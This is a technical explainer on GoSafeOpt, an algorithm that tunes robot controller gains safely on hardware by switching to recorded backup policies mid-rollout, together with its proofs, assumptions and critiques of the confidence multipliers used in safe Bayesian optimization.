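# GoSafeOpt: a method for tuning robot controllers safely across separate safe regions

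## The problem: finding the best controller without a single failure

GoSafeOpt is an algorithm for tuning a robot's controller through trials on the real machine, for cases where one bad trial can break the robot. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, presented it as a way to find the best safe settings even when they lie apart from the ones already known to work. The paper appeared in volume 320 of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, in a collection on risk-aware autonomous systems. Bhavya Sukhija, Matteo Turchetta, David Lindner and Andreas Krause worked at ETH Zurich, Sebastian Trimpe at RWTH Aachen University, and Dominik Baumann at Aalto and Uppsala universities. All but Lindner had presented an earlier version, *Towards Safe Global Optimality in Robot Learning with GoSafe*, at the NeurIPS conference in 2021.

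A controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Its behaviour depends on a few numbers, such as the gains that set how strongly it corrects an error. Engineers usually take initial values from a mathematical model of the robot, then adjust them by hand on the machine because the model is never quite right. Bayesian optimization can automate this adjustment. It fits a statistical model to the experiments so far and uses it to pick the next one, so it needs few trials. But Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) pointed out in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* that the most informative trial usually lies far from the current settings, so the method often tries unstable controllers early on, which would make a flying quadrotor crash.

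The policy parameters a are the numbers that determine how the controller behaves. The state x describes the robot at one moment, using quantities such as positions and velocities. A rollout is one experiment on the robot from a fixed starting state. Each rollout gives noisy measurements of an objective f(a), which scores how well the robot did its task, and a constraint value g(a), the smallest safety margin during the rollout. For example, if the danger is a wall, g(a) can be the robot's smallest distance from it. The rollout is safe if g(a) is zero or more. If a task has several constraints, a safe rollout has to satisfy all of them.

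The problem is then to maximize f(a) subject to g(a) ≥ 0. This is harder than ordinary constrained optimization because f and g are unknown in advance and every trial must satisfy the constraint, not just the final answer. The task would be hopeless without any prior knowledge, so methods of this kind assume that the engineer can supply at least one safe setting to start from, even if it performs badly. For a mobile robot, Sukhija and colleagues suggest a controller that barely moves the robot.

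### Predicting a controller nobody has tried

A safe method has to assess new parameters before running them, which is possible only if similar parameters give similar results. Such methods usually express this assumption with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untried parameter. The model relies mainly on a function called the kernel, which specifies how strongly the values at two parameters are correlated. With the usual kernels, the correlation weakens with distance, so the prediction at a new point depends mostly on the nearest measurements, and the uncertainty is small close to past experiments and large far from them.

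The prediction μ(a) and its standard deviation σ(a) together give a confidence interval:

prediction ± multiplier × standard deviation, or μ(a) ± √β · σ(a)

Suppose the model predicts a constraint value of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a multiplier of 2, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used on their quadrotor, the interval runs from a lower bound l(a) of 0.3, the plausible worst case, to an upper bound u(a) of 1.1. A larger multiplier makes the method more cautious and slower to learn. In the safety proofs, its value depends on how irregular the unknown function is allowed to be.

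### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

SafeOpt, the algorithm on which GoSafeOpt builds, uses these intervals to decide what it may try. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, tested it on film recommendations and on data from spinal cord stimulation in injured rats. Their version considered a trial safe if the objective itself stayed above a threshold. This is awkward for robots because performance and safety often conflict. The shortest path, for example, may run close to an obstacle. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, therefore gave safety its own constraint functions, and GoSafeOpt uses this form.

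The algorithm maintains a safe set, meaning all the parameters it currently holds to be safe. At the start this is just the setting or settings that the engineer supplied. A parameter a′ in the set certifies a new parameter a if

l(a′) − L · ‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

Here ‖a − a′‖ is the distance between the two parameters, and the Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast the constraint value can change as the parameters change. The rule starts with the worst plausible margin at a′ and subtracts L‖a − a′‖, the most that the margin could shrink between a′ and a. If the result is zero or more, a passes. With several constraints, a must pass for each.

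Suppose a controller has a single gain, currently 1.0, with a lower bound of l = 0.3 and L = 1. Every gain within 0.3 of the current one is certified safe, so the safe set covers 0.7 to 1.3. With L = 2, the same lower bound would certify only gains within 0.15. Returning to L = 1, suppose the robot next runs with a gain of 1.3. If the lower bound there is 0.2, the safe set extends to 1.5. The steps get shorter as the search nears the edge of the truly safe region because the safety margin shrinks.

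SafeOpt experiments only with two groups of parameters in the safe set. Possible maximizers are those that could still be the best, because their upper bound on the objective is at least as high as the best lower bound found so far. Expanders are those whose measurement could show at least one new parameter to be safe if it came out as well as the upper bound permits. The algorithm tests whichever parameter in either group has the widest confidence interval. Measuring expanders either enlarges the safe set or establishes that it cannot grow further, and measuring maximizers narrows down where the optimum lies.

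Testing expanders helps SafeOpt find better parameters. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always ran the safe parameter with the highest upper bound on the objective. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average across 100 random test functions, each with 100 safe starting points. The simpler rule sometimes skipped low-scoring points at the edge of the safe set, and so never found the better ones beyond them.

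### Why the rule cannot cross an unsafe gap

The truly safe parameters may not form one connected region. In the single-gain example, suppose that gains from 0.5 to 1.6 and from 2.2 to 3.0 are safe, gains between these two regions make the robot unstable, and the best gain is 2.6. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) note in *GoSafe* that separate safe regions occur even in linear systems with adjustable parameters.

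SafeOpt, started at 1.0, will never reach 2.6, because its rule cannot certify a point across an unsafe gap. If a parameter b is unsafe, g(b) is below zero. Since g changes by at most L per unit of distance, g(a′) must be less than L · ‖b − a′‖ for every safe a′. The lower bound l(a′) is no higher than g(a′), so it is also less than L · ‖b − a′‖, and b fails the test. Every point within the certified distance of a′ is therefore safe. If a point across the gap lay within that distance, so would the whole straight line from a′ to it. Every point on that line would then be safe, and the line would join the two regions, leaving no gap. More experiments do not help, because the argument holds for any a′ in the region, however well the algorithm has measured it.

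The proof above assumes that L is a true limit and that the confidence intervals hold. It does not cover the variant that Berkenkamp and colleagues used in their quadrotor work. They dropped L because it has to be guessed, and accepted any parameter whose own lower bound cleared the threshold. In practice, this variant also tends to stay in the safe region where it starts, because with typical kernels it can certify only parameters near past observations. Far from the data, the uncertainty returns to its starting level and the lower bound drops below the threshold.

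Sui and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They promised only to find the best parameters within the set that repeated use of the rule could reach from the starting point, and argued that no safe algorithm could do better. That holds if an experiment is a black box, where the experimenter chooses the parameters, starts the run and sees only the result.

### GoSafe: crossing the gap with a backup ready

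A rollout on a robot takes time and somebody can watch it, so it is not a black box. If the robot is heading toward a failure, the computer can switch to another controller before anything breaks. GoSafe, which Baumann, Alonso Marco, Turchetta and Trimpe presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2021, relies on this ability to switch during a rollout. Three of the four went on to work on GoSafeOpt.

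To switch safely, the algorithm has to know which controllers can rescue the robot from which states. GoSafe therefore extends the safe set from parameters alone to pairs of parameters and states. A pair (a, x) belongs to the set if a robot that starts in state x under parameters a will stay safe. The certification rule gains a second distance:

l(a′, x′) − L_a · ‖a − a′‖ − L_x · (‖x − x′‖ + μ) ≥ 0

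L_a and L_x limit how fast the constraint value changes with the parameters and the state, respectively. GoSafe divides the state space into a grid, and μ is the largest distance between a real state and its nearest grid point. The search has three stages.

1. **Local search.** The robot always starts from its normal starting state, and the algorithm runs ordinary SafeOpt.
2. **State exploration.** The robot starts from other states as well, using only pairs that the rule has certified. The purpose is to map the states from which some known controller can recover, and a better controller is not the goal here.
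3. **Global search.** The robot tries parameters outside the safe set. If its state reaches the border of the mapped states, the algorithm switches to a backup policy, meaning parameters already held safe from that state.

If a rollout in the third stage finishes without touching the border, its parameters are safe. They may belong to a new safe region, and the first two stages then start again from there. If the rollout is interrupted at the border, its parameters may still be safe, so GoSafe retries them if the map later grows enough that the same rollout would no longer hit the border. The order of the stages matters because, with a small map, almost every global trial would be interrupted. Because of these interruptions, GoSafe can also miss the best parameters if they drive the robot through states it cannot safely map, even when the whole motion is safe.

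Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that swings in a horizontal plane with a pole hinged to its end. The controller has to balance the pole upright, which is hard because the system is fast and unstable. They tuned two gains, one for the angle of the pole and one for the angle of the arm, and required both angles to stay within 90 degrees of their target. The first 20 steps were local search, so the best controller found by then was also the best that SafeOpt could find. The next 100 steps were state exploration. In the global search that followed, the backup policy stopped most trials early, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region containing a controller with a slightly better reward. The pole never dropped in any run.

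They also ran a Bayesian optimization method that steers away from likely failures but does not rule them out. With a smoother model to speed up its search, it found a similar optimum after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe was therefore safer but needed many more experiments. Its performance benefit is less clear, because the improvement over the first region was small and results from one pendulum are not enough to judge how often a second region is worth finding. The experimenters also stopped the state exploration after a fixed number of steps, whereas the proof that GoSafe finds the optimum requires the safe set to grow as far as it can.

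### What happens as state variables are added

State exploration limits GoSafe to simple machines. With ten grid values per state variable, two variables give 100 grid points and six give a million. Describing a robot hand by its position and velocity in three dimensions takes six variables. The safe set contains pairs of a state and a controller setting, so GoSafe has to combine each of those million states with every candidate setting. Three gains with ten values each give 1,000 settings, and therefore a billion pairs.

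A coarser grid does not solve this, because the rule subtracts L_x · μ from every margin, so wide grid spacing uses up the margin and leaves little that can be certified. More state variables also mean more experiments as well as more computing time. The second stage learns about states by running the robot from them, the region it has to cover grows with each added variable, and every experiment takes time and wears the robot. Sukhija and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kirschner and others on high-dimensional search, say this becomes difficult with more than three state variables, a limit that excludes most real robots. GoSafeOpt keeps the switch to a backup policy but drops the grid, and uses the safe rollouts it has to run anyway to learn which states are recoverable.

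## How GoSafeOpt works

GoSafeOpt alternates between two stages. Local safe exploration runs only parameters in the safe set, while global exploration tries parameters outside it with a backup policy ready. Both stages use a store of backups. Each pair (a, x) in the store records that the robot was in state x during a safe rollout with parameters a. At the start, the store holds only the engineer's safe parameters, each paired with the fixed starting state.

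### Local safe exploration: collecting backups along the way

The local stage chooses its experiments as SafeOpt does, but GoSafeOpt also saves the states that each rollout passes through. It measures the state at regular intervals during the rollout and afterwards adds every measured state to the store, together with the parameters that were running. A five-second rollout with 100 measurements a second therefore yields 500 backups. These backups replace GoSafe's state exploration.

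A stored pair (a, x) means that if the robot is ever in state x again, switching to parameters a will keep it safe from then on. This is true only if the system is Markovian, meaning that its next state depends on the present state and the running controller, not on how the robot got there. Suppose a rollout with parameters a passed through x after two seconds and stayed safe to the end. If another controller later brings the robot to x and the computer switches to a, the robot will repeat the rest of that safe rollout.

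The state therefore has to include everything that affects the motion. For a robot arm, that means both position and velocity. An arm 10 cm from a wall may be moving toward the wall or away from it, and the same controller might keep it safe in one case but not in the other.

The promise also depends on the constraint value being a minimum along the path. The rest of a rollout is part of the whole rollout, so its smallest margin cannot be lower than that of the whole:

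g(a, x) ≥ g(a, x₀) ≥ 0

Here x₀ is the fixed starting state, and g(a, x) is the constraint value of a rollout that starts in x. This argument fails for a limit on a running total. Suppose the robot may use 10 units of energy per rollout, and a safe rollout with controller a used 7, 4 of them after reaching x. If another controller has used 8 units when it arrives at x, switching to a brings the total to 12, which is over the limit. Sukhija and colleagues therefore restrict the method to constraints that are a minimum over the visited states, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle.

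The same inequality determines how much margin the algorithm can assume. The algorithm has one lower bound, l(a), for the whole rollout and uses it for every state stored from that rollout. This is cautious because some states may have more margin than l(a) indicates. For example, if the arm passes closest to the wall in the first second and then moves away, the later states have more margin. The algorithm cannot use this extra margin because it assumes only one measurement of the constraint value per rollout.

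The local stage ends when the safe set has stopped growing and the confidence intervals of all possible maximizers and expanders are narrower than a chosen tolerance. By then the algorithm has found the best parameters SafeOpt could have reached, to within that tolerance.

### Global exploration and the boundary condition

In the global stage, the algorithm picks the parameter outside the safe set whose constraint value is most uncertain. This choice does not depend on the objective, so the algorithm may try parameters that look likely to perform poorly. Far from all past experiments, the uncertainty is nearly the same everywhere, so the model provides little basis for choosing which distant parameter to try first.

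The computer then starts the rollout and checks a boundary condition at every measurement. It lets the risky parameters continue as long as the store contains at least one pair (a_s, x_s) with

l(a_s) ≥ L_x · (‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ)

Here x is the current state, L_x is an upper bound on how fast the constraint value changes with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the robot can move between two measurements. If there are several constraints, the same pair must pass for all of them. If no pair passes, the computer switches to a backup policy.

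The left side is the worst plausible margin of the backup's rollout. The right side is the most that this margin could shrink because the robot is not exactly in the stored state and will move before the next measurement. When a pair passes, its parameters can still keep the robot safe from any state it could reach by then.

Suppose the nearest stored pair has l = 0.3, with L_x = 2 and Ξ = 0.02. When the robot is 0.12 away from the stored state, the right side is 2 × (0.12 + 0.02) = 0.28, which is below 0.3, so the rollout continues. At the next measurement the distance is 0.14 and the right side is 0.32, so the backup takes over. The remaining margin is then 0.3 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.02, which is small but still safe.

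The allowance Ξ keeps the margin from falling below zero between measurements. The condition lets a risky rollout continue while the robot is within l/L_x − Ξ = 0.13 of the stored state. A robot 0.13 away at one measurement can be at most 0.15 away by the next, where the margin is zero. Without Ξ, the rollout could continue up to 0.15 away, and the robot might be 0.17 away at the next measurement, with a calculated margin of −0.04 and no backup known to work.

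More frequent measurements make the test less strict. If halving the interval halves Ξ to 0.01, the radius grows to 0.14. Sensor noise makes the test stricter. If each measured state can be off by 0.01, the distance between two of them can be off by 0.02. Sukhija and colleagues add this error to Ξ, which reduces the original radius of 0.13 to 0.11.

If several backups are available when the computer has to switch, it picks the one with the largest remaining margin, l(a_s) − L_x · ‖x − x_s‖, which may not be the nearest. Suppose a second pair has a lower bound of 0.5 and lies 0.235 away. It also fails the boundary condition, since 2 × 0.255 = 0.51 exceeds the lower bound, but its remaining margin is 0.03, so the computer picks it over the nearer pair, whose margin is 0.02. That backup then runs until the end of the experiment.

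If the measurements are close enough together, the areas around successive stored states of a safe rollout overlap and form a tube around its path. During a risky rollout, the robot can therefore move beyond the area around a single stored state, travelling a long way inside one tube or passing into another.

### After the rollout: a new safe region or the fail list

If the rollout finishes without switching to a backup, its parameters are safe. At every measurement, some backup would have kept the robot safe from that state onward, which is possible only if the state itself was safe. Ξ covers the moments between measurements. The algorithm then adds the parameters to the safe set, the measurements to the model and the visited states to the store.

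At this point the algorithm has established only that the new constraint value is not negative, so it sets the lower bound to 0. The new parameters cannot yet serve as a backup, because even if the robot were exactly in one of their stored states, the condition would require 0 ≥ 2 × 0.02, which is false. Before the next local stage, the algorithm recalculates the lower bound with the new measurement included. If the model now predicts a constraint value of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a multiplier of 2 gives a lower bound of 0.3, and the stored states become usable. Local exploration can then spread from the new parameters, as if the engineer had supplied a second safe setting.

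In the earlier single-gain example, the best gain, 2.6, lay in a second safe region. After exploring the lower region, GoSafeOpt might try 1.9, which makes the robot unstable. The robot then leaves the covered states, and a backup takes over. GoSafeOpt might also try 2.3. If the robot moves much as it did with the lower gains, it stays within the covered states, and GoSafeOpt adds 2.3 to the safe set. From there, local exploration can reach 2.6.

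As in GoSafe, parameters may still be safe even if their experiment was interrupted. The algorithm puts them on a fail list, along with the state where the backup took over, and does not retry them for now. It adds no measurement to the model, because the robot finished the rollout under different parameters and the result describes neither setting. An interrupted experiment therefore adds only an entry to the list. The neighbours of the failed parameters remain as uncertain as before, so the algorithm may well try them next.

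Parameters can also come off the fail list. As backups accumulate, the algorithm rechecks the boundary condition at each listed state. This takes some computation but no experiments. In the worked example, the switch came at a distance of 0.14, where the condition required a lower bound of 0.32. If further local experiments raise the bound from 0.3 to 0.33, or a new safe rollout passes closer to that state, the parameters become eligible for another trial. The store of backups only grows and the algorithm never lowers a lower bound, so a state that is covered once stays covered. The second attempt will therefore get past the old switching point, though it may be cut short at a later one.

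The search stops when the local stage has finished and every candidate is either in the safe set or on the fail list. This requires a finite list of candidates, so the engineer first has to divide a continuous range of gains into separate values. When the search ends, the algorithm returns the safe parameters with the highest lower bound on the objective. This favours settings with well-established performance over those with one lucky measurement.

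### What "scalable" means

The word "scalable" in the paper's title refers to the number of state variables. During a risky rollout, the computer has to finish each check before the next measurement arrives. It calculates the lower bounds ahead of time, between experiments, so each check only requires calculating distances. The work for each distance grows linearly with the number of state variables. Going from six variables to twelve doubles that work, whereas GoSafe's grid, with ten values per variable, would become a million times larger.

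The computer may have to compare the present state with every stored pair, and fifty rollouts with 500 states each give 25,000 pairs. For their robot experiments, Sukhija and colleagues used a simplified test with fewer stored states.

The check takes little computation, but GoSafeOpt has backups only near states that safe rollouts happened to visit. On a small system, the state exploration that Baumann and colleagues built into GoSafe can map areas that GoSafeOpt would miss. In six or twelve dimensions, the narrow regions around a few dozen paths fill only a tiny part of the space. GoSafeOpt will therefore stop a controller that moves the robot in an unfamiliar way, even if that controller performs well. Sukhija and colleagues suggest a hybrid that also explores the states actively, but leave it to future work.

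Fixing the starting state helps keep the problem small. If the start varies between rollouts, the engineer's initial settings must be safe for every possible start. For a continuous range of starting states, Sukhija and colleagues propose dividing the range into a grid, as GoSafe does, which would bring back part of the old difficulty.

GoSafeOpt also does not scale to many policy parameters. Ten gains with ten possible values each give ten billion candidates, and the search cannot end until the global stage has run an experiment on every candidate that the local stage has not certified. Large parameter spaces are hard for SafeOpt too. Sukhija and colleagues did not address them, but expect that existing extensions of SafeOpt could be combined with GoSafeOpt.

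This is often acceptable for ordinary controllers. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that an established controller structure typically leaves fewer than ten parameters to tune, and that tens of experiments may then be enough. A neural network controller has thousands or millions of parameters, which is far too many for this approach.

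### Doing without a model of the robot

GoSafeOpt's statistical model predicts a score and a safety margin directly from the policy parameters, without learning how the robot moves, and its backups are records of what the robot has already done. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) places this kind of controller tuning alongside methods that learn the dynamics, a rule that predicts the next state from the present state and the motor command. Tuning needs a controller structure chosen in advance and a few experiments on the hardware. Stenger and colleagues point out that learning the dynamics can reduce the amount of data needed, but that the result then depends heavily on the accuracy of the learned model, which is hard to achieve. GoSafeOpt avoids this dependence, but it cannot predict where an untried controller will take the robot, so it has to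 run the controller and monitor what happens.

The algorithm in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a set of all the dynamics models consistent with the data so far. It carries out a plan only if, under every model in the set, the robot would respect the constraints and end in a known safe area. The robot learns as it operates and doesn't have to return to a starting state between experiments, whereas GoSafeOpt requires such returns. But Prajapat and colleagues state that their method cannot discover disconnected safe policies, because doing so would require running policies that might be unsafe. GoSafeOpt does run such policies and relies on the backup to interrupt them in time.

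*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) allows for random disturbances such as wind. Its method learns how the state evolves, how likely a controller is to stay safe, and how likely the robot is to end where it can be reset. These models can then be used to assess untried controllers. During learning, the method tries only controllers that its confidence bounds already certify, so it has no counterpart to GoSafeOpt's global stage.

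*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a closer relative, SOOPER. It too switches to a safe fallback policy mid-rollout, but it uses a learned dynamics model to decide when. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost the fallback would still incur, and switches when the sum reaches a set budget. It can therefore enforce a limit on total energy use, which GoSafeOpt cannot. It also works with standard deep reinforcement learning, whereas Wendl and colleagues describe safe Bayesian optimization as limited to a few parameters. However, SOOPER needs a fallback policy from earlier data or a simulator, and a model with reliable uncertainty estimates. GoSafeOpt can start from one safe setting, but the engineer has to supply limits such as L_x and Ξ, and the backup may trigger too late if they are set too low.

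## What the proofs guarantee, and what they assume

Sukhija and colleagues prove two main results about GoSafeOpt. With high probability every experiment is safe, and under a further condition the algorithm comes as close as desired to the best safe controller. Both results need five assumptions.

1. The engineer knows at least one safe setting to start from.
2. The objective and the constraint values vary smoothly. The engineer knows Lipschitz constants for them, as well as an RKHS norm bound, which limits how irregular they can be. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that belongs to the Gaussian process's kernel.
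3. Measurement errors are independent of each other, and large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution of known width.
4. Between two measurements the state moves no farther than a known distance Ξ, whichever controller is running.
5. Each constraint value is the smallest margin along the robot's path.

The distance Ξ can be hard to estimate. Sukhija and colleagues suggest using a simulator or careful experiments with the initial safe controller. But Ξ has to hold for every controller the algorithm might try, and experiments with a controller that barely moves the robot reveal little about how far an aggressive controller could move it in a hundredth of a second. Known limits on the motors may give a better estimate.

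The proofs also assume that the robot is deterministic, meaning that the same controller started from the same state always produces the same path. A gust of wind while a backup controller is running would violate this assumption.

### Every experiment is safe with high probability

The safety result, Theorem 4.1, lets the engineer choose an acceptable risk δ between 0 and 1. If the assumptions hold and the confidence multiplier has its theoretical value, all experiments are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, the chance of any unsafe experiment in the whole search is at most 1%, however many experiments it runs.

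The proof relies on confidence intervals that, with the theoretical multiplier, contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. An earlier proof by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig covers the local stage. For the global stage, Sukhija and colleagues show that the robot is safe before and after a switch to a backup, and when no switch occurs.

Before the robot switched to a backup, the boundary condition held at every measurement, so some backup could have kept the robot safe from each state it passed through. Those states were therefore safe.

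A switch happens at the first measurement where no backup meets the condition. At least one backup met it at the previous measurement, and the robot has since moved at most Ξ farther from that backup's stored state, so that backup's remaining margin is still at least zero. The computer picks the backup with the largest remaining margin, so the backup it picks is safe for the rest of the rollout. If the condition already fails at the rollout's first measurement, the robot is still in its starting state, where every stored controller is safe.

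If no switch occurs, the argument for the time before a switch applies to the whole rollout, so the tried parameters are safe. The safe set remains correct when the algorithm adds them, and the same reasoning applies to the next experiment.

Sensor noise can also make checks of the boundary condition unreliable. Sukhija and colleagues prove that enlarging Ξ makes a single check reliable with probability 1 − δ₂. But a rollout can contain hundreds of checks, so δ₂ has to be very small unless the sensor error has a hard limit.

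### Finding the best controller, if it is discoverable

The safe global optimum a\* is the best of all the safe parameters. Under Theorem 4.3, if a\* becomes "discoverable" at some point in the search, then for any tolerance ε, the algorithm will recommend parameters that score within ε of a\* after finitely many experiments, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

An optimum is discoverable once the safe set contains parameters from which local exploration can reach it. Each step on the way, from a′ to a, has to satisfy

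g(a′) − ε − L · ‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

This is the SafeOpt rule, except that it uses the true constraint value minus the tolerance instead of the lower bound. The theorem therefore guarantees that GoSafeOpt will find the best controller once it has a safe controller in the same region, but not that it will find that first safe controller.

Lemma A.18 describes when the algorithm will find a way into the region of the optimum a\*. There must be a parameter b outside the safe set from which local exploration can reach a\*, and at every measurement the robot's path under b must stay close enough to the stored states that no backup takes over. The robot's path under a\* itself may be quite different.

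Suppose a robot arm can reach a shelf by passing a post on either side. All the controllers in the starting region pass on the left, while those in a second safe region, including the best one overall, pass on the right. Every path on the right soon leaves the states covered by backups, so the computer interrupts each of these trials. The search therefore returns the best of the controllers that pass on the left. We can't tell from the fail list what the search missed, because the list contains both unsafe parameters and safe ones whose trials were cut short.

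Sukhija and colleagues argue that many practical tasks meet the lemma's conditions, because good controllers tend to visit much the same states as other safe ones. This is plausible when a robot must follow a given path, since every acceptable controller must stay near it, but less so when a task allows very different motions. The claim rests on experience, and the theorem does not prove it.

Ending the local stage too early can also keep the algorithm from finding a better safe region. In a one-dimensional toy problem with two safe regions, Sukhija and colleagues started the algorithm in the region without the optimum and allowed 20 experiments. It converged faster with five local steps per stage than with ten, because it reached the better region sooner. With one local step followed by up to ten global ones, the global search failed and the algorithm stayed at a poor optimum. All the experiments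 were safe. The theorem assumes that each local stage runs to completion, which may not be possible when the number of experiments is fixed.

Even a finite number of experiments can be far more than a robot can run. The proven limit on the length of a local stage grows with the number of reachable parameters and at least quadruples when ε is halved.

The theorem also covers only the finite list of candidates. If the engineer picked them from a continuous range, a better value may lie between two of them. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) study safe search without discretizing the range in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*.

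Proposition 4.4 states that, under SafeOpt, an optimum that is not discoverable from the initial settings never becomes discoverable. The proofs show that, given enough experiments, GoSafeOpt does at least as well as SafeOpt, to within ε, and that it does better if it finds a safe setting in a better region. This is a narrower claim than Sukhija and colleagues' conclusion that GoSafeOpt "provably performs better than SafeOpt". With few experiments, GoSafeOpt could do worse, because its global trials use up experiments that SafeOpt would run in the first region.

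### The confidence multiplier in theory

Both theorems require confidence intervals that contain the true values for all parameters and after every experiment. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the multiplier that most analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms use:

√β = B + R · √(2 · (γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B is the RKHS norm bound, and R describes the size of the measurement noise. The maximum information gain γ is the most information the experiments so far could have provided about the unknown function, so the multiplier grows as the search continues.

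If B = 10, R = 0.1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is about 10.5, and nearly all of it comes from B. In the earlier example, with a prediction of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the lower bound would drop from 0.3 to −1.4. The algorithm could not then use this setting to certify others. The standard deviation would first have to fall below 0.07.

The engineer therefore needs a number for B, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers cannot currently derive one from what they typically know about a machine. The norm is large for functions that oscillate quickly or change abruptly, but this intuition does not provide a figure. There are several exact formulas for the norm. Fiedler and colleagues explain that these require the function itself or its exact values, and that numerical methods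 based on them generally give lower limits on the norm, whereas safety needs an upper one.

### What happens with a fixed multiplier

In practice, researchers choose a fixed multiplier instead. Fiedler and colleagues list multipliers of 2 (Berkenkamp and colleagues), 3 (GoSafe) and 4 (GoSafeOpt), and point out that all such choices void the theoretical guarantee. GoSafeOpt used 4 in one of its robot tasks and 3 in the others. Trimpe co-wrote both the GoSafeOpt paper and this critique.

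To see whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 noisy data sets, fitted a Gaussian process to each, and checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the prediction. On average, the function went outside these bounds for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average, so the failures must have been concentrated in some of the functions.

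It is unclear over what interval the functions in this test were defined. Fiedler and colleagues give it as −2 to 2 in the preprint, with data only from 0 to 1, but as 0 to 1 in the journal version. If the preprint is right, some of the failures may have occurred far from any data.

They also ran SafeOpt itself with a multiplier of 2. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe experiment. This was the worst of 100 functions, and the average was 3.95%, according to the results table in the journal version. For comparison, they ran SafeOpt with a sharper version of the theoretical multiplier and three values of B. The true norm was 10.

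| SafeOpt setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance measures how far the search got from the safety threshold towards the best possible value. With the correct B there were no unsafe runs, but almost a third of the runs never started exploring. Doubling B raised this share to more than two thirds. Choosing a very large B as a precaution is therefore not a solution, and an engineer who doesn't know the true norm cannot tell which values count as very large.

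An average failure rate of 3.95% is too high for a robot that a single failure could break. But these tests ran SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2, whereas GoSafeOpt uses 3 or 4, which gives wider intervals that fail less often. The tests also used artificial functions, and nobody knows the norm of a real robot's constraint function. They therefore show that a fixed multiplier can fail in practice, but not how often GoSafeOpt would fail.

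### Proposed repairs

Sukhija and colleagues had acknowledged the problem before this critique appeared. They write that the assumptions are hard to verify, but point out that researchers have used similar methods safely in many applications. In their own experiments, they took plausible ranges for the settings from a simulator, then refined most of them through careful trials on the hardware. They also call for more research on the gap between theory and practice.

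This is a sensible way to set up a robot, but safety then depends on how closely the simulator matches the machine. Fiedler and colleagues object that where every failure is serious, there can be no tuning phase on the hardware, because those trials must be safe too. In the preprint, they suggest that such algorithms are "cautious" in practice but do not ensure strict safety.

Their own solution is LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, which removes the norm from the safety rule. If a measurement at a′ gives the value y, and the noise never exceeds a known limit E, LoSBO certifies a if

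y − E − L · ‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

The true value at a′ cannot be below y − E. With y = 0.5, E = 0.1 and L = 1, every parameter within 0.4 of a′ is safe. If L and E are correct, this guarantee is certain, not just highly probable. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe parameter to try next, so a poor multiplier can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

In the same comparison, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, almost always started exploring, and reached a final performance of 90.90%, higher than SafeOpt reached with any setting. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions and added 10%, which an engineer with an unknown robot cannot do. But they argue that L is easier to interpret than B, because it limits how steeply the result can change, and that engineers can get it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. They have no proof that LoSBO finds the optimum,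 and suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L and E are unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. They also give an example of how abruptly performance can change. A system slowly comes to rest if its state is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step, but diverges if the factor is 1.0001. The steepest changes may therefore lie at or beyond the edge of the safe region, where the engineer cannot safely measure them.

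Another method, co-developed by GoSafeOpt co-author Baumann, estimates the norm from the data instead. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and uses a value near the top of the range as B. A neural network can raise this estimate as an extra precaution. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two. The method also improved the controller of a real Furuta pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

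The settings allow a 10% chance that B is too low and a 1% chance that the confidence intervals fail for other reasons. The guaranteed probability of a safe search is therefore only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this figure holds with 99% confidence. The proof also assumes that the true function's norm behaves like a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prior assumption about the unknown function. PACSBO, an earlier algorithm from 2024, also estimated the norm, but its guarantee covered only the estimate, not the safety of the search.

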